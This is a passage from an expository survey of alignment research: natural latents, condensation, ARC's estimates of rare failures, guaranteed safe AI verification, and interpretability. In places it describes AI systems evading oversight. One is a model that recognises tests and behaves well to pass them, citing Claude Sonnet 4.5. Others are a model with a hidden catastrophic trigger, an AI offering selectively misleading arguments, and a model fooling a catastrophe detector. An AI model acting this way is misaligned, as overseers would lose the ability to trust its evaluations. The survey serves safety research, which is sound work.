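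The plan fails if people misread the concept, so most of the research is about abstraction. Interpretability researchers usually choose a unit, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and ask what it stands for. The unit often responds to several unrelated things, and some people conclude from this that networks are irreducibly messy. Wentworth thinks the researchers guessed at the units and need a theory of which ones to look for.

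The shared concepts don't need to match exactly. Suppose an AI maximises a score $V$ that stays within $\epsilon$ of what people value, $U$, in every possible situation. The option it picks is then at most $2\epsilon$ worse, by $U$, than the best one available. A $V$ that matches $U$ only in familiar situations is dangerous, because hard optimisation tends to lead to situations where the two differ.

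Wentworth wants definitions of human concepts that hold up even against a clever adversary. He takes an example of this robustness from information theory. An engineer who fears that a device leaks secrets by radio might require zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside the device. An adversary can still extract secrets using more complicated statistics. If the engineer requires zero *mutual information* instead, no analysis of the radio signal can reveal anything about the signals inside.

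Shared concepts would not be enough without the retargeting step. Wentworth expects networks to learn roughly human concepts, but he gave ordinary reward training only about a 10% chance of aiming the network at the right one. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so the concept that best predicts their ratings is closer to "what raters will approve of" than to "what is good for people".

### Natural latents

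A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. Two models can make identical predictions using quite different latent variables, so agreement about predictions doesn't show that two minds share any concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a latent variable in one mind must have a counterpart in the other.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observed variables. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

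- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: an observer can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes the result on two cards, then makes a separate toss for each card and adds that result to it. Let $\Lambda$ be the shared toss. A reader can learn it from either card, so redundancy holds exactly. Once the reader knows the shared toss, the first card gives no further information about the second, so mediation also holds exactly. The extra toss on the first card meets neither condition, because a reader can't learn it from the second card and knowing it doesn't explain why the cards agree.

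Most real cases are approximate. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two runs are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. But each run only narrows the bias to a range of about three percentage points either side of an estimate. Both runs usually reveal a coarser fact, such as whether heads or tails came up more often. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Carol starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and calculate that the second run leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) Most of Carol's remaining uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of cases in which the coin is nearly fair.

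The side that comes up more often is therefore almost perfectly redundant, meaning it can almost always be recovered from either run. But it is a poor mediator, because it doesn't explain everything the runs share. Two runs with 90% heads have more in common than a majority of heads. A finer summary, such as the coin's bias rounded to the nearest five percentage points, explains more of what the runs share but is harder to recover from either run.

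### Why a shared concept would follow

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. If $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy over the same two observables, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. When the conditions hold only approximately,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \leq \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

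The left side is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains given $\Lambda$. On the right, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share given $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains given $X_1$ alone or $X_2$ alone, whichever is larger.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an independent algebraic proof. Someone who knows $\Lambda$ and then sees $X_1$ has at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ of uncertainty left about $\Lambda'$. What they learned about $\Lambda'$ from seeing $X_1$ is also limited, because it is no more than what they learned about $X_2$ and $\Lambda'$ together. Since they already knew $\Lambda$, they learned at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ about $X_2$, and once they know $X_2$ there is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$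 left to learn about $\Lambda'$. Adding the three amounts gives the bound. In Carol's case $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero, so the coin's bias determines which side won the first run to within about 0.12 bits.

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. They make the same predictions about the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that explains everything the observables share. If Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's latent determines hers, no matter how his model works internally. If his is redundant too, each latent determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept, though they may represent it differently.

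No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since it trivially accounts for whatever $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Alice's guarantee must hold for that choice, so $X_1$ alone must determine her latent. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

The theorem guarantees only that information about the concept is somewhere in Bob's latent, not that any one component represents it or that anyone could feasibly decode it. A network that merely stored its raw input would satisfy the theorem's conclusion, because the input contains the concept. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

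The error terms also grow quickly. Suppose smudges make each card show the wrong result for the shared toss 10% of the time. Either card then leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss, and the theorem guarantees only that another mind's mediator leaves at most 0.94 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the toss. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, even approximately. An exact one exists only if each observable determines the value of some common quantity and the two are otherwise independent.

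### What three years of work produced

Natural latents were the main advance Wentworth reported at the end of 2023. His earlier mathematics required infinite systems and handled approximation poorly, but the new conditions apply to any probabilistic model. He hoped to prove a "grand theorem" that certain structures inside trained systems come to match the natural abstractions in their environment. Researchers could then build what he calls a pragmascope, which would measure which parts of an environment a wide variety of minds would recognise as distinct things. They would train a network on the environment, find the structures the theorem identifies and translate them into a form people can read.

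The grand theorem is still missing, and the first serious attempt to apply the existing theory went badly. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor on top of an existing image generator. The editor was meant to let users change natural latents inside the network, for example to move one person's head and nothing else. At every step they tried the easiest and crudest method, hoping that even a failure would be informative. The editor did not work very well, they learned little from it, and they came to see the project as a major mistake. An earlier experiment on a small network trained on handwritten digits had worked about as well, but in that case they were satisfied if anything in the image moved naturally. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

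At the end of 2024, Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He had largely given up hope that the wider field would soon agree on a common framework and speed up. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. His median guess was that the new reasoning models were overhyped. If so, he thought about ten years remained and another AI winter was likely soon, but no winter came.

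The main theorem appeared in its finished form in 2025, but a companion result failed. It concerned a weaker version of redundancy, used in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. In this version, a single observable must give nearly as much information about $\Lambda$ as all of them together, but an observer need not be able to recover $\Lambda$ from it. Such latents can contain randomness of their own. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that any latent meeting the weaker condition could be replaced by a nearly as good one that meets the strict condition, so that results about strict latents would apply to both kinds.

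*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was one step in that argument. Its theorem was that if a latent satisfies the laxer condition with a small error, replacing it with a random draw based on $X_2$ alone gives a new latent that satisfies the condition with a similarly controlled error. About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the old one. Lorell had seen similar numerical cases and taken them for rounding errors. Lorell (2025) then proved a replacement theorem using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the pair's usual measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, so errors from successive steps can be added up. Lorell also found numerically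 that another conjecture, meant to help rescue the original argument, was false in its most general form.

In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reported that he and Gillen were still trying to prove the exchange itself. The central theorem doesn't depend on any of this. The episode shows that outsiders can check the work and that its authors accept corrections, which could not be said of MIRI's research during its private years. It also shows that a plausible claim about two observables and one latent can pass its authors' numerical checks and still be false.

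In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth called natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and wrote that the pair's main work was now finding the next one. He divides the problem into two halves, and the territory-first half is to work out which properties of physical systems make certain abstractions suit them. In this half, natural latents specify what information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it and little about the laws that relate the resulting variables. A theory of circuits, for example, needs Ohm's law as well as the knowledge that voltage and current matter.

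The mind-first half, which concerns how patterns in data become structures in a network, is much less developed. Wentworth thinks it probably needs singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of the surface that training descends. A commenter objected that the basic theory describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the network, while real training only explores nearby settings. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, training would need a number of steps exponential in 1,000 to find it. If training can assemble the solution from useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the exponent falls to about 50. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but if it is right, what a network learns, and therefore which concepts anyone could find in it, depends on the path of training as well as on the environment.

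Very few people work on finding concepts that people and AI systems share. *Natural abstractions*, a page of the 2025 Shallow Review, estimates that the area has between one and ten full-time researchers, including those working on related theories.

### Condensation

The closest rival is Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation. In a review, *Condensation* (2025), Demski compares it to an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. For example, differential equations get their own notebook, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both.

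*Elementary Condensation* (2026) works through a small numerical example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If each word has a separate entry, the entry takes two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Looking up the first two words then takes four bits, although they contain only three bits of information together because they share a topic. Filing the topic once, under all three words, reduces every lookup to the minimum number of bits. Filing it under only the second and third words means that looking up the first two takes four bits again.

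Eisenstat proved that any two schemes that come close enough to the minimum for every question must place nearly the same information at and above each level of sharing. A natural latent is a simple special case, with one shared entry and a private remainder for each observable. Condensation can also describe hierarchies, such as a concept shared by eight variables above others shared by two or four, so it better matches human concepts, which overlap and nest.

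One limit of the theory is that near-minimal schemes do not always exist. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables determine the third. Each variable alone should therefore take one bit, and any two or all three should take two. Solving for the sizes of the entries gives one bit for the entry shared by each pair and *minus* one bit for the entry shared by all three, which is impossible. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its assumptions about visitors asking several questions at once and clerks fetching every matching notebook are hard to justify except by the results they give.

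Condensation has had a first trial on language models. *Elementary Condensation* scored three ways of extracting concepts from small networks: a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into features that are mostly switched off; principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation; and random directions, as a control. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also came first, by a smaller margin, on the openings of children's stories, including with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Principal component analysis won clearly when the shared concept was which of fifty words had appeared earlier. On random passages of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately.

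The score can rank methods, and some results differed from what the experimenter expected. As the trial's author states, it did not test the agreement theorem, which is what matters for sharing concepts with an AI.

### From gases to human values

Critics of Wentworth's programme think its examples are too simple to support a general theory of concepts. One commenter on the 2025 update compared Wentworth and his co-author to the philosophers whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few observations to the most general principles. The commenter felt that natural latents lump together things that even introductory linguistics separates, such as a particular object and a category like "tree". Another commenter argued that a formula for good concepts is as unlikely as a formula for a strong economy, since thousands of separate ideas go into each.

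Wentworth answers in the update that if abstractions really are natural, researchers can learn about them from many ordinary physical systems and check the mathematics against each. His main example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, are useful for prediction. Any observer without perfect knowledge of the starting state, whether a person, an alien or a superintelligence, has to rely on those quantities. The temperature is a natural latent because an observer can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

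That is a good argument about gases, and it shows that some concepts depend more on the world than on the mind. But according to the reply, physical systems in general should provide feedback, and several weeks of work on fluids, a natural next step, produced nothing notable. That is a short trial, but so far the examples that work are mostly those for which physicists or statisticians already knew the right summary.

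Human values, the plan's target, are also much further from physics. Another objection is that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different architecture might have no reason to use them. An AI trained on human writing needs these concepts to predict what people do, which partly answers the objection. But the plan requires a concept that stays correct in situations no person has faced, and extending people's judgements to such situations is harder than predicting the judgements people make. One participant in the discussion added that good outcomes require being able to point at an AI's concept of human values, which is different from the AI having one.

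A commenter separately objected to retargeting, arguing that values are spread throughout a mind, with no single place where someone could write in a new goal. A defender replied that people can easily plan for goals they do not hold, and that problem-solvers constantly redirect their own search towards subproblems.

The commenter was inclined to accept that an edit might work for a few minutes, but doubted that it would last. If someone made a small change to the brain of a smart person alone on an island for fifty years, to make them spend much of that time on one chosen mathematical problem, that person would sooner or later ask themselves why they were doing it. Removing the ability to ask would probably damage the open-ended curiosity needed to solve the problem. Wentworth's plan needs the edit to last while the AI learns and perhaps rewrites itself. Tiling theorems address this persistence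 problem, but they do not yet apply to trained networks. Finding the thing to edit may also be hard. Wentworth once searched for a simple probabilistic model inside a set of equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria navigate by chemical signals, but his criteria left the answer so underdetermined that the calculation was extremely unstable.

### A test on a real network

To settle whether the theory finds shared concepts, researchers would have to make predictions from it before looking inside a network. They could start with a system that has no ready-made summary, such as video of everyday objects, and calculate its natural latents from the data alone. They would then train several networks, with different designs and random starting points, on the raw recordings. For each network, they would have to use the theory to identify which component carries each latent. Changing that component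 should change the network's predictions as if only that feature of the scene had changed, even in conditions absent from the training data. The image editor was an informal version of this last step, done without the earlier steps that would have shown which part of the theory was wrong.

The plan would have no basis if equally accurate networks relied on different latents, or if the edits worked only on familiar scenes. If the predictions held and were more accurate than those from simpler methods, Wentworth would have the link between theory and networks that he now lacks. The theory cannot yet be tested this way because no result connects a natural latent in the data to a particular component of a network.

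Condensation allows an easier test now. *Elementary Condensation* proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts agree as closely as the theorem predicts. If both are trained on activations from the same network, agreement would show only that the method gives stable results. Using two separately trained networks, preferably of different designs, would make the experiment relevant to whether people can share concepts with an AI.

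Retargeting needs a separate experiment. Researchers could train an agent that makes long plans, replace its goal with another concept found inside it, and let it keep learning. For retargeting to succeed, the new goal would have to keep guiding the agent's choices long after the agent had learned new skills, including on tasks where the old and new goals conflict.

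## Proofs and formal estimates about trained networks

Neither tiling theorems nor natural latents have yet led to firm conclusions about any trained network. Other researchers start with a trained network's weights and try to work out how often the network will do something terrible.

Testing is a poor way to answer that question when the behaviour is rare. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users send the model a billion requests a day, it fails about once a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ as a range of probabilities in which plain sampling is impractical, although heavy use can make such events almost certain to happen eventually. A model that can recognise a test is even harder to catch,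 since it can behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

A proof about a trained network's behavior would be conclusive, but it would have to cover every possible input and rule out every unlucky coincidence among billions of weights. Nobody knows how to write one for a large network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, therefore looks for formal estimates, which are weaker than proofs but much easier to obtain. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" still rely on proofs, but about something simpler than the network.

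### Estimates in place of proofs

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they cannot prove. For example, a whole number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes below $N$ that differ by 2, and so infinitely many in all. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but most number theorists believe it. The same reasoning about $x$ and $x+1$ predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is false because one number in each pair must be even. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* calls such estimates heuristic arguments, and the second example shows why they have to stay open to revision.

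A small circuit shows how the revision works. Take three fair bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and let the output be 1 when

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ or } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3).$$

Each bracket is true with probability $\tfrac14$. The chance that at least one is true is the sum of the two chances minus the chance that both are true. If the brackets are independent, both are true with probability $\tfrac1{16}$, which gives

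$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac7{16}.$$

But the brackets share $x_2$. Both are true exactly when all three bits are 1, and that has probability $\tfrac18$. With this correction the estimate becomes

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac18 = \tfrac38,$$

which is the true value, since three of the eight possible inputs (110, 011 and 111) give an output of 1. Anyone can check eight inputs by hand. Nobody could check every input of a circuit with 300 input bits, but an estimator can still go through its gates in order and keep track of the correlations that matter.

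Estimates of this kind can address questions that sampling cannot. One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output, produces all zeros. Treating the output bits as independent coin tosses gives a probability of about 63% that one does. Finding such an input by trial and error would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

Christiano and his co-authors wanted a program, a *heuristic estimator*, that would evaluate such arguments as a proof checker evaluates proofs. A proof checker only confirms valid proofs, whereas a heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. Its guesses should also meet certain conditions, such as being consistent with proofs and unaffected by irrelevant arguments. In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator that met all their conditions, and their best attempt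 sometimes produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Even an ideal estimator can be misled by valid arguments, unlike a proof checker. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either $+1$ or $-1$, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone proves that $A$ is $+1$, and the estimate rises to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. This matters if an AI supplies the arguments. A valid proof is equally good whoever wrote it, but a hostile author of heuristic arguments can mention only the correlations that make a system look safe.

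### From a circuit to a network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such estimates in training. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which developers build a "catastrophe detector" that marks each output of a model as catastrophic or not. They search for kinds of input on which the model often fails, and train it to fail less on them. The search needs an estimate of the failure rate at every step, and random sampling gives an uninformative zero when failures are rare.

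Knowing the network's structure could make this probability much easier to estimate. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$. A developer would need about $10^{18}$ samples to estimate it by testing the whole system, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. ARC doesn't expect people to understand a real network's structure. Its explanations would be formal objects, perhaps as large and unreadable as the network itself, which an algorithm would take as input.

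In 2025, ARC adopted random sampling as the benchmark for its progress. Averaging a network's output over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the output's variance. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, if it is given a short explanation of the particular network. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.

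"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means that the estimator must not assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose the initial estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. If inputs are $n$ bits long, the new estimate should be only $100/2^n$, because there is no structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. This caution suits a system that may behave differently when observed, though it seems excessive for ordinary software.

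The main reason to believe the conjecture is the intuition that a persistent surprise should have a cause. Suppose a simple estimate predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 half the time, but the circuit actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. The cause may be that several gates share inputs, as with $x_2$ above, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, in which case the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. This intuition is not a proof, and the conjecture has surprising consequences. For example, it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play any games.

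### Tests against random sampling

ARC's early experiments on language models were not encouraging. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would pick a given word fragment as its top choice, when this happened far too rarely to measure by ordinary sampling. The tests used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one to four layers. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the networks' internals beat ordinary sampling but lost to black-box methods.

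Sampling has also improved since then. The 2026 follow-up on rare events estimates a tiny probability as the product of larger ones. If one input in ten reaches a first score, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, nine steps are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion, and each step needs only a modest number of samples. To be useful for measuring risk, ARC's methods therefore have to outperform better sampling methods than simple averaging.

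After the language-model tests, ARC got much better results on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the task was to estimate the average output over random inputs.

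Their estimator starts from the known distribution of the inputs, a bell curve, and calculates approximately how the activity in each successive layer is distributed, without ever running the network. This is easy for a single neuron. If the signal entering a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. With many neurons, the estimator also has to track how they vary together, just as the circuit estimate had to account for $x_2$. It does this with *cumulants*, whose first two orders are the means and covariances and whose higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically small, of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ at width $n$, so an estimator that ignores the higher orders loses little accuracy.

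Wu and colleagues proved that as a network's width $n$ grows, with its depth fixed and the error target small enough, their best algorithm needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers networks with polynomial functions in place of ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, beat ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

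The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, with a computing budget equal to 5,695 random samples. Sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The new algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

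These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling because ARC made no serious effort to optimise them for hardware. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

Depth remains a problem. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest with a $100,000 prize pool for algorithms that predict a random network's average activity within a fixed computing budget. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write their code. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and contestants reported that sampling methods achieved the best raw scores. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep,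 according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on powers of the ratio of depth to width. That ratio is eight times smaller in the second phase, so a win there for ARC's approach would show less than a win in the first phase would have.

### What training adds

A random network has not learned anything, so it has no dangerous behaviour to find. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares its result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each small change that training makes to the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder. Training builds specific correlations into a network, and the current algorithm may discard them because they are of high order. An estimator for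 trained networks would need extra input specifying which correlations to keep.

ARC hopes to produce that advice by running an "explaining" algorithm alongside training, which would record each piece of structure as it appears in the network. If the algorithm takes as long as the training itself, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. ARC also uses this approach to answer a worst-case objection. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. Nobody could extract an explanation from the finished weights of a network scrambled this way, but someone who had watched the program being written might still have one.

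That is a reasonable answer in principle, since developers control their own training runs, but it doesn't help with existing networks unless someone repeats the training. The explaining algorithm is also still mostly an aspiration. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It has also extended its methods to other random problems, such as those in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. But in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

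Another gap is that the requests people send to a chatbot, unlike a bell curve, have no formula. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs by sampling them, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool people but nothing has shaped the inputs that way. This makes sense for inputs from ordinary users, but less sense for inputs that people deliberately craft to make a model misbehave. ARC has spent very little time on the question.

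### Guaranteed safe AI

The second approach relies on proof, though usually not about a large network's inner workings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an absolute proof or something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

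Suppose an AI designs a controller for a 100-litre water tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, water enters at no more than 3 litres a second and the inlet valve takes at most 2 seconds to close. The AI proposes to start closing the valve when the tank holds 90 litres. At most 6 more litres can enter, so the level never exceeds 96 litres. A verifier can confirm this without knowing how the AI came up with the design.

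The verifier can also be much simpler than the AI. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows the rules, which a program short enough for people to read line by line can do. AI systems already write mathematical proofs that such programs accept. The verifier also avoids the Löbian obstacle. It examines one proposal at a time, and people trust it after inspecting it themselves, so no system has to endorse its own reasoning or a successor's.

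This makes guaranteed safe AI a borderline case. An AI may do most of the work, including writing the proofs, but the checker would reject a false proof. By the test of who would notice an error, that part of the plan is not a Godzilla strategy. However, an AI may also write the world model, and the checker cannot test whether water really enters at 3 litres a second. People still make the decisive judgement if they examine the model and the specification. If the model is too large for anyone to read and only other AIs have reviewed it, Wentworth's objection applies again, even if the proofs are sound.

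The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, launched a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with a planned budget of £59 million. Under ARIA's original plan, researchers would build mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, develop AI systems that produce solutions together with proofs, and test the combination on practical problems. The goal was a "gatekeeper", a system that would let another AI's proposals through only if they came with adequate guarantees.

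### Hardness and the limits of proof

Results from complexity theory limit both approaches. No known method can quickly decide, for every circuit, whether some input makes it output 1 (the satisfiability problem). Similar results apply to many questions about neural networks, including some about finding the circuits inside them. So there is probably no fast procedure that correctly determines, for every network, whether it is safe.

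However, such results concern the hardest possible cases. Programs routinely solve very large satisfiability problems from practical engineering, and trained networks may also be easier than the worst case. ARC's estimates also don't require finding the dangerous input. In one of ARC's examples, a model behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody can factorise. Testers couldn't produce that input, but an estimate based on the model's structure might still reveal the risk, and developers could then train it away. For guaranteed safe AI, difficulty in finding proofs would reduce the system's usefulness more than its safety, because the gatekeeper can reject any proposal that arrives without a proof.

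It is unclear how much less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can formally verify. It notes that a physicist can usually write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the image-processing method she uses to recognise her mother. Much of modern AI's value comes from skills that people can't usually write down, and developers under commercial pressure may be reluctant to give them up.

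A more serious objection is that the model may not match the world. If someone fits a stronger pump to the tank and water enters at 6 litres a second, 12 litres can come in before the valve closes, and the tank overflows at 102 litres. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is now false. Supporters reply that a world model needs to include only the effects that bear on the specification, and that it can deliberately overstate the dangers. For example, an engineer might assume 10 litres a second and close the valve at 80 litres. Several models, or a probability distribution over models, can also cover cases where experts disagree. The Singapore Consensus, which is sympathetic to this research, still describes sound models of physical effects as "challenging to construct".

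This kind of caution works well for tanks, where engineers know what can go wrong, but it is less reassuring when a very capable AI chooses the plan. Suppose a world model wrongly counts one plan in 10,000 as safe. A plan picked at random is very unlikely to be misjudged. But an AI that searches a million plans for the most effective will come across about a hundred misjudged ones, and these may well score highest because they skip safety measures that would make them less effective. The model's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

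A safety proof also needs a specification of what counts as harm. "Never exceeds 100 litres" is enough for a tank, but the specification for an AI that advises governments or designs medicines would have to define injury, consent or manipulation in terms of the quantities in the world model, and a model of molecules has no variable for consent. The best answer is to start with narrow tasks that have clear specifications, such as writing software without certain security flaws. That could make the world considerably safer, including against attacks by other AIs, but it doesn't align a general-purpose superintelligence.

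ARC's scheme has the same problem because it needs a catastrophe detector. ARC suggests using a team of language models that investigate each output, which would still mean relying on AI to oversee AI. An estimate of how often the detector will raise an alarm is only as good as the detector, and ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. ARC's proposed remedy is to work out why the detector normally stays silent and to flag any case in which it stays silent for a different reason. Nobody has yet turned that idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it was mostly on hold in 2026 while ARC worked on its estimators.

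## Reverse-engineering neural networks by human effort

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain what the parts of a trained network compute in terms people can follow, whereas ARC is willing to use explanations that no person could read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. If people could read everything a model had learned, they could find its goals and see whether it was planning to deceive them, without relying on a second AI. They could then repair the model or refuse to run it.

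Outward behaviour is not enough to show that a model is aligned. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), from Neel Nanda's language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an example from 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers then found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

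Wentworth thinks that good enough interpretability tools would supply nearly all the safety in any plan that used them. A commenter on his Godzilla argument had proposed hundreds of automatic safeguards based on interpretability, each searching a network for something suspicious, such as a part that works out how quickly poisons kill people. Wentworth replied that the tools would take such a plan from almost no chance of working to almost certain success. With tools that good, people could probably do much the same things without a second AI, which would add little and might make the system more brittle.

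His claim is plausible for tools that reveal everything important, but weaker for partial tools, because an AI might apply them to far more of a model's activity than people could. A hidden goal could also be in whatever part of the network a method leaves unexplained, so that part matters as much as what the method finds.

### Features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation with 5,000 numbers is a point $x$ in a space of 5,000 dimensions. Researchers usually assume that each concept the model uses corresponds to a direction $v$, called a *feature*, in this space, and that $v \cdot x$ measures how strongly the concept is present.

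Interpreting a network one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

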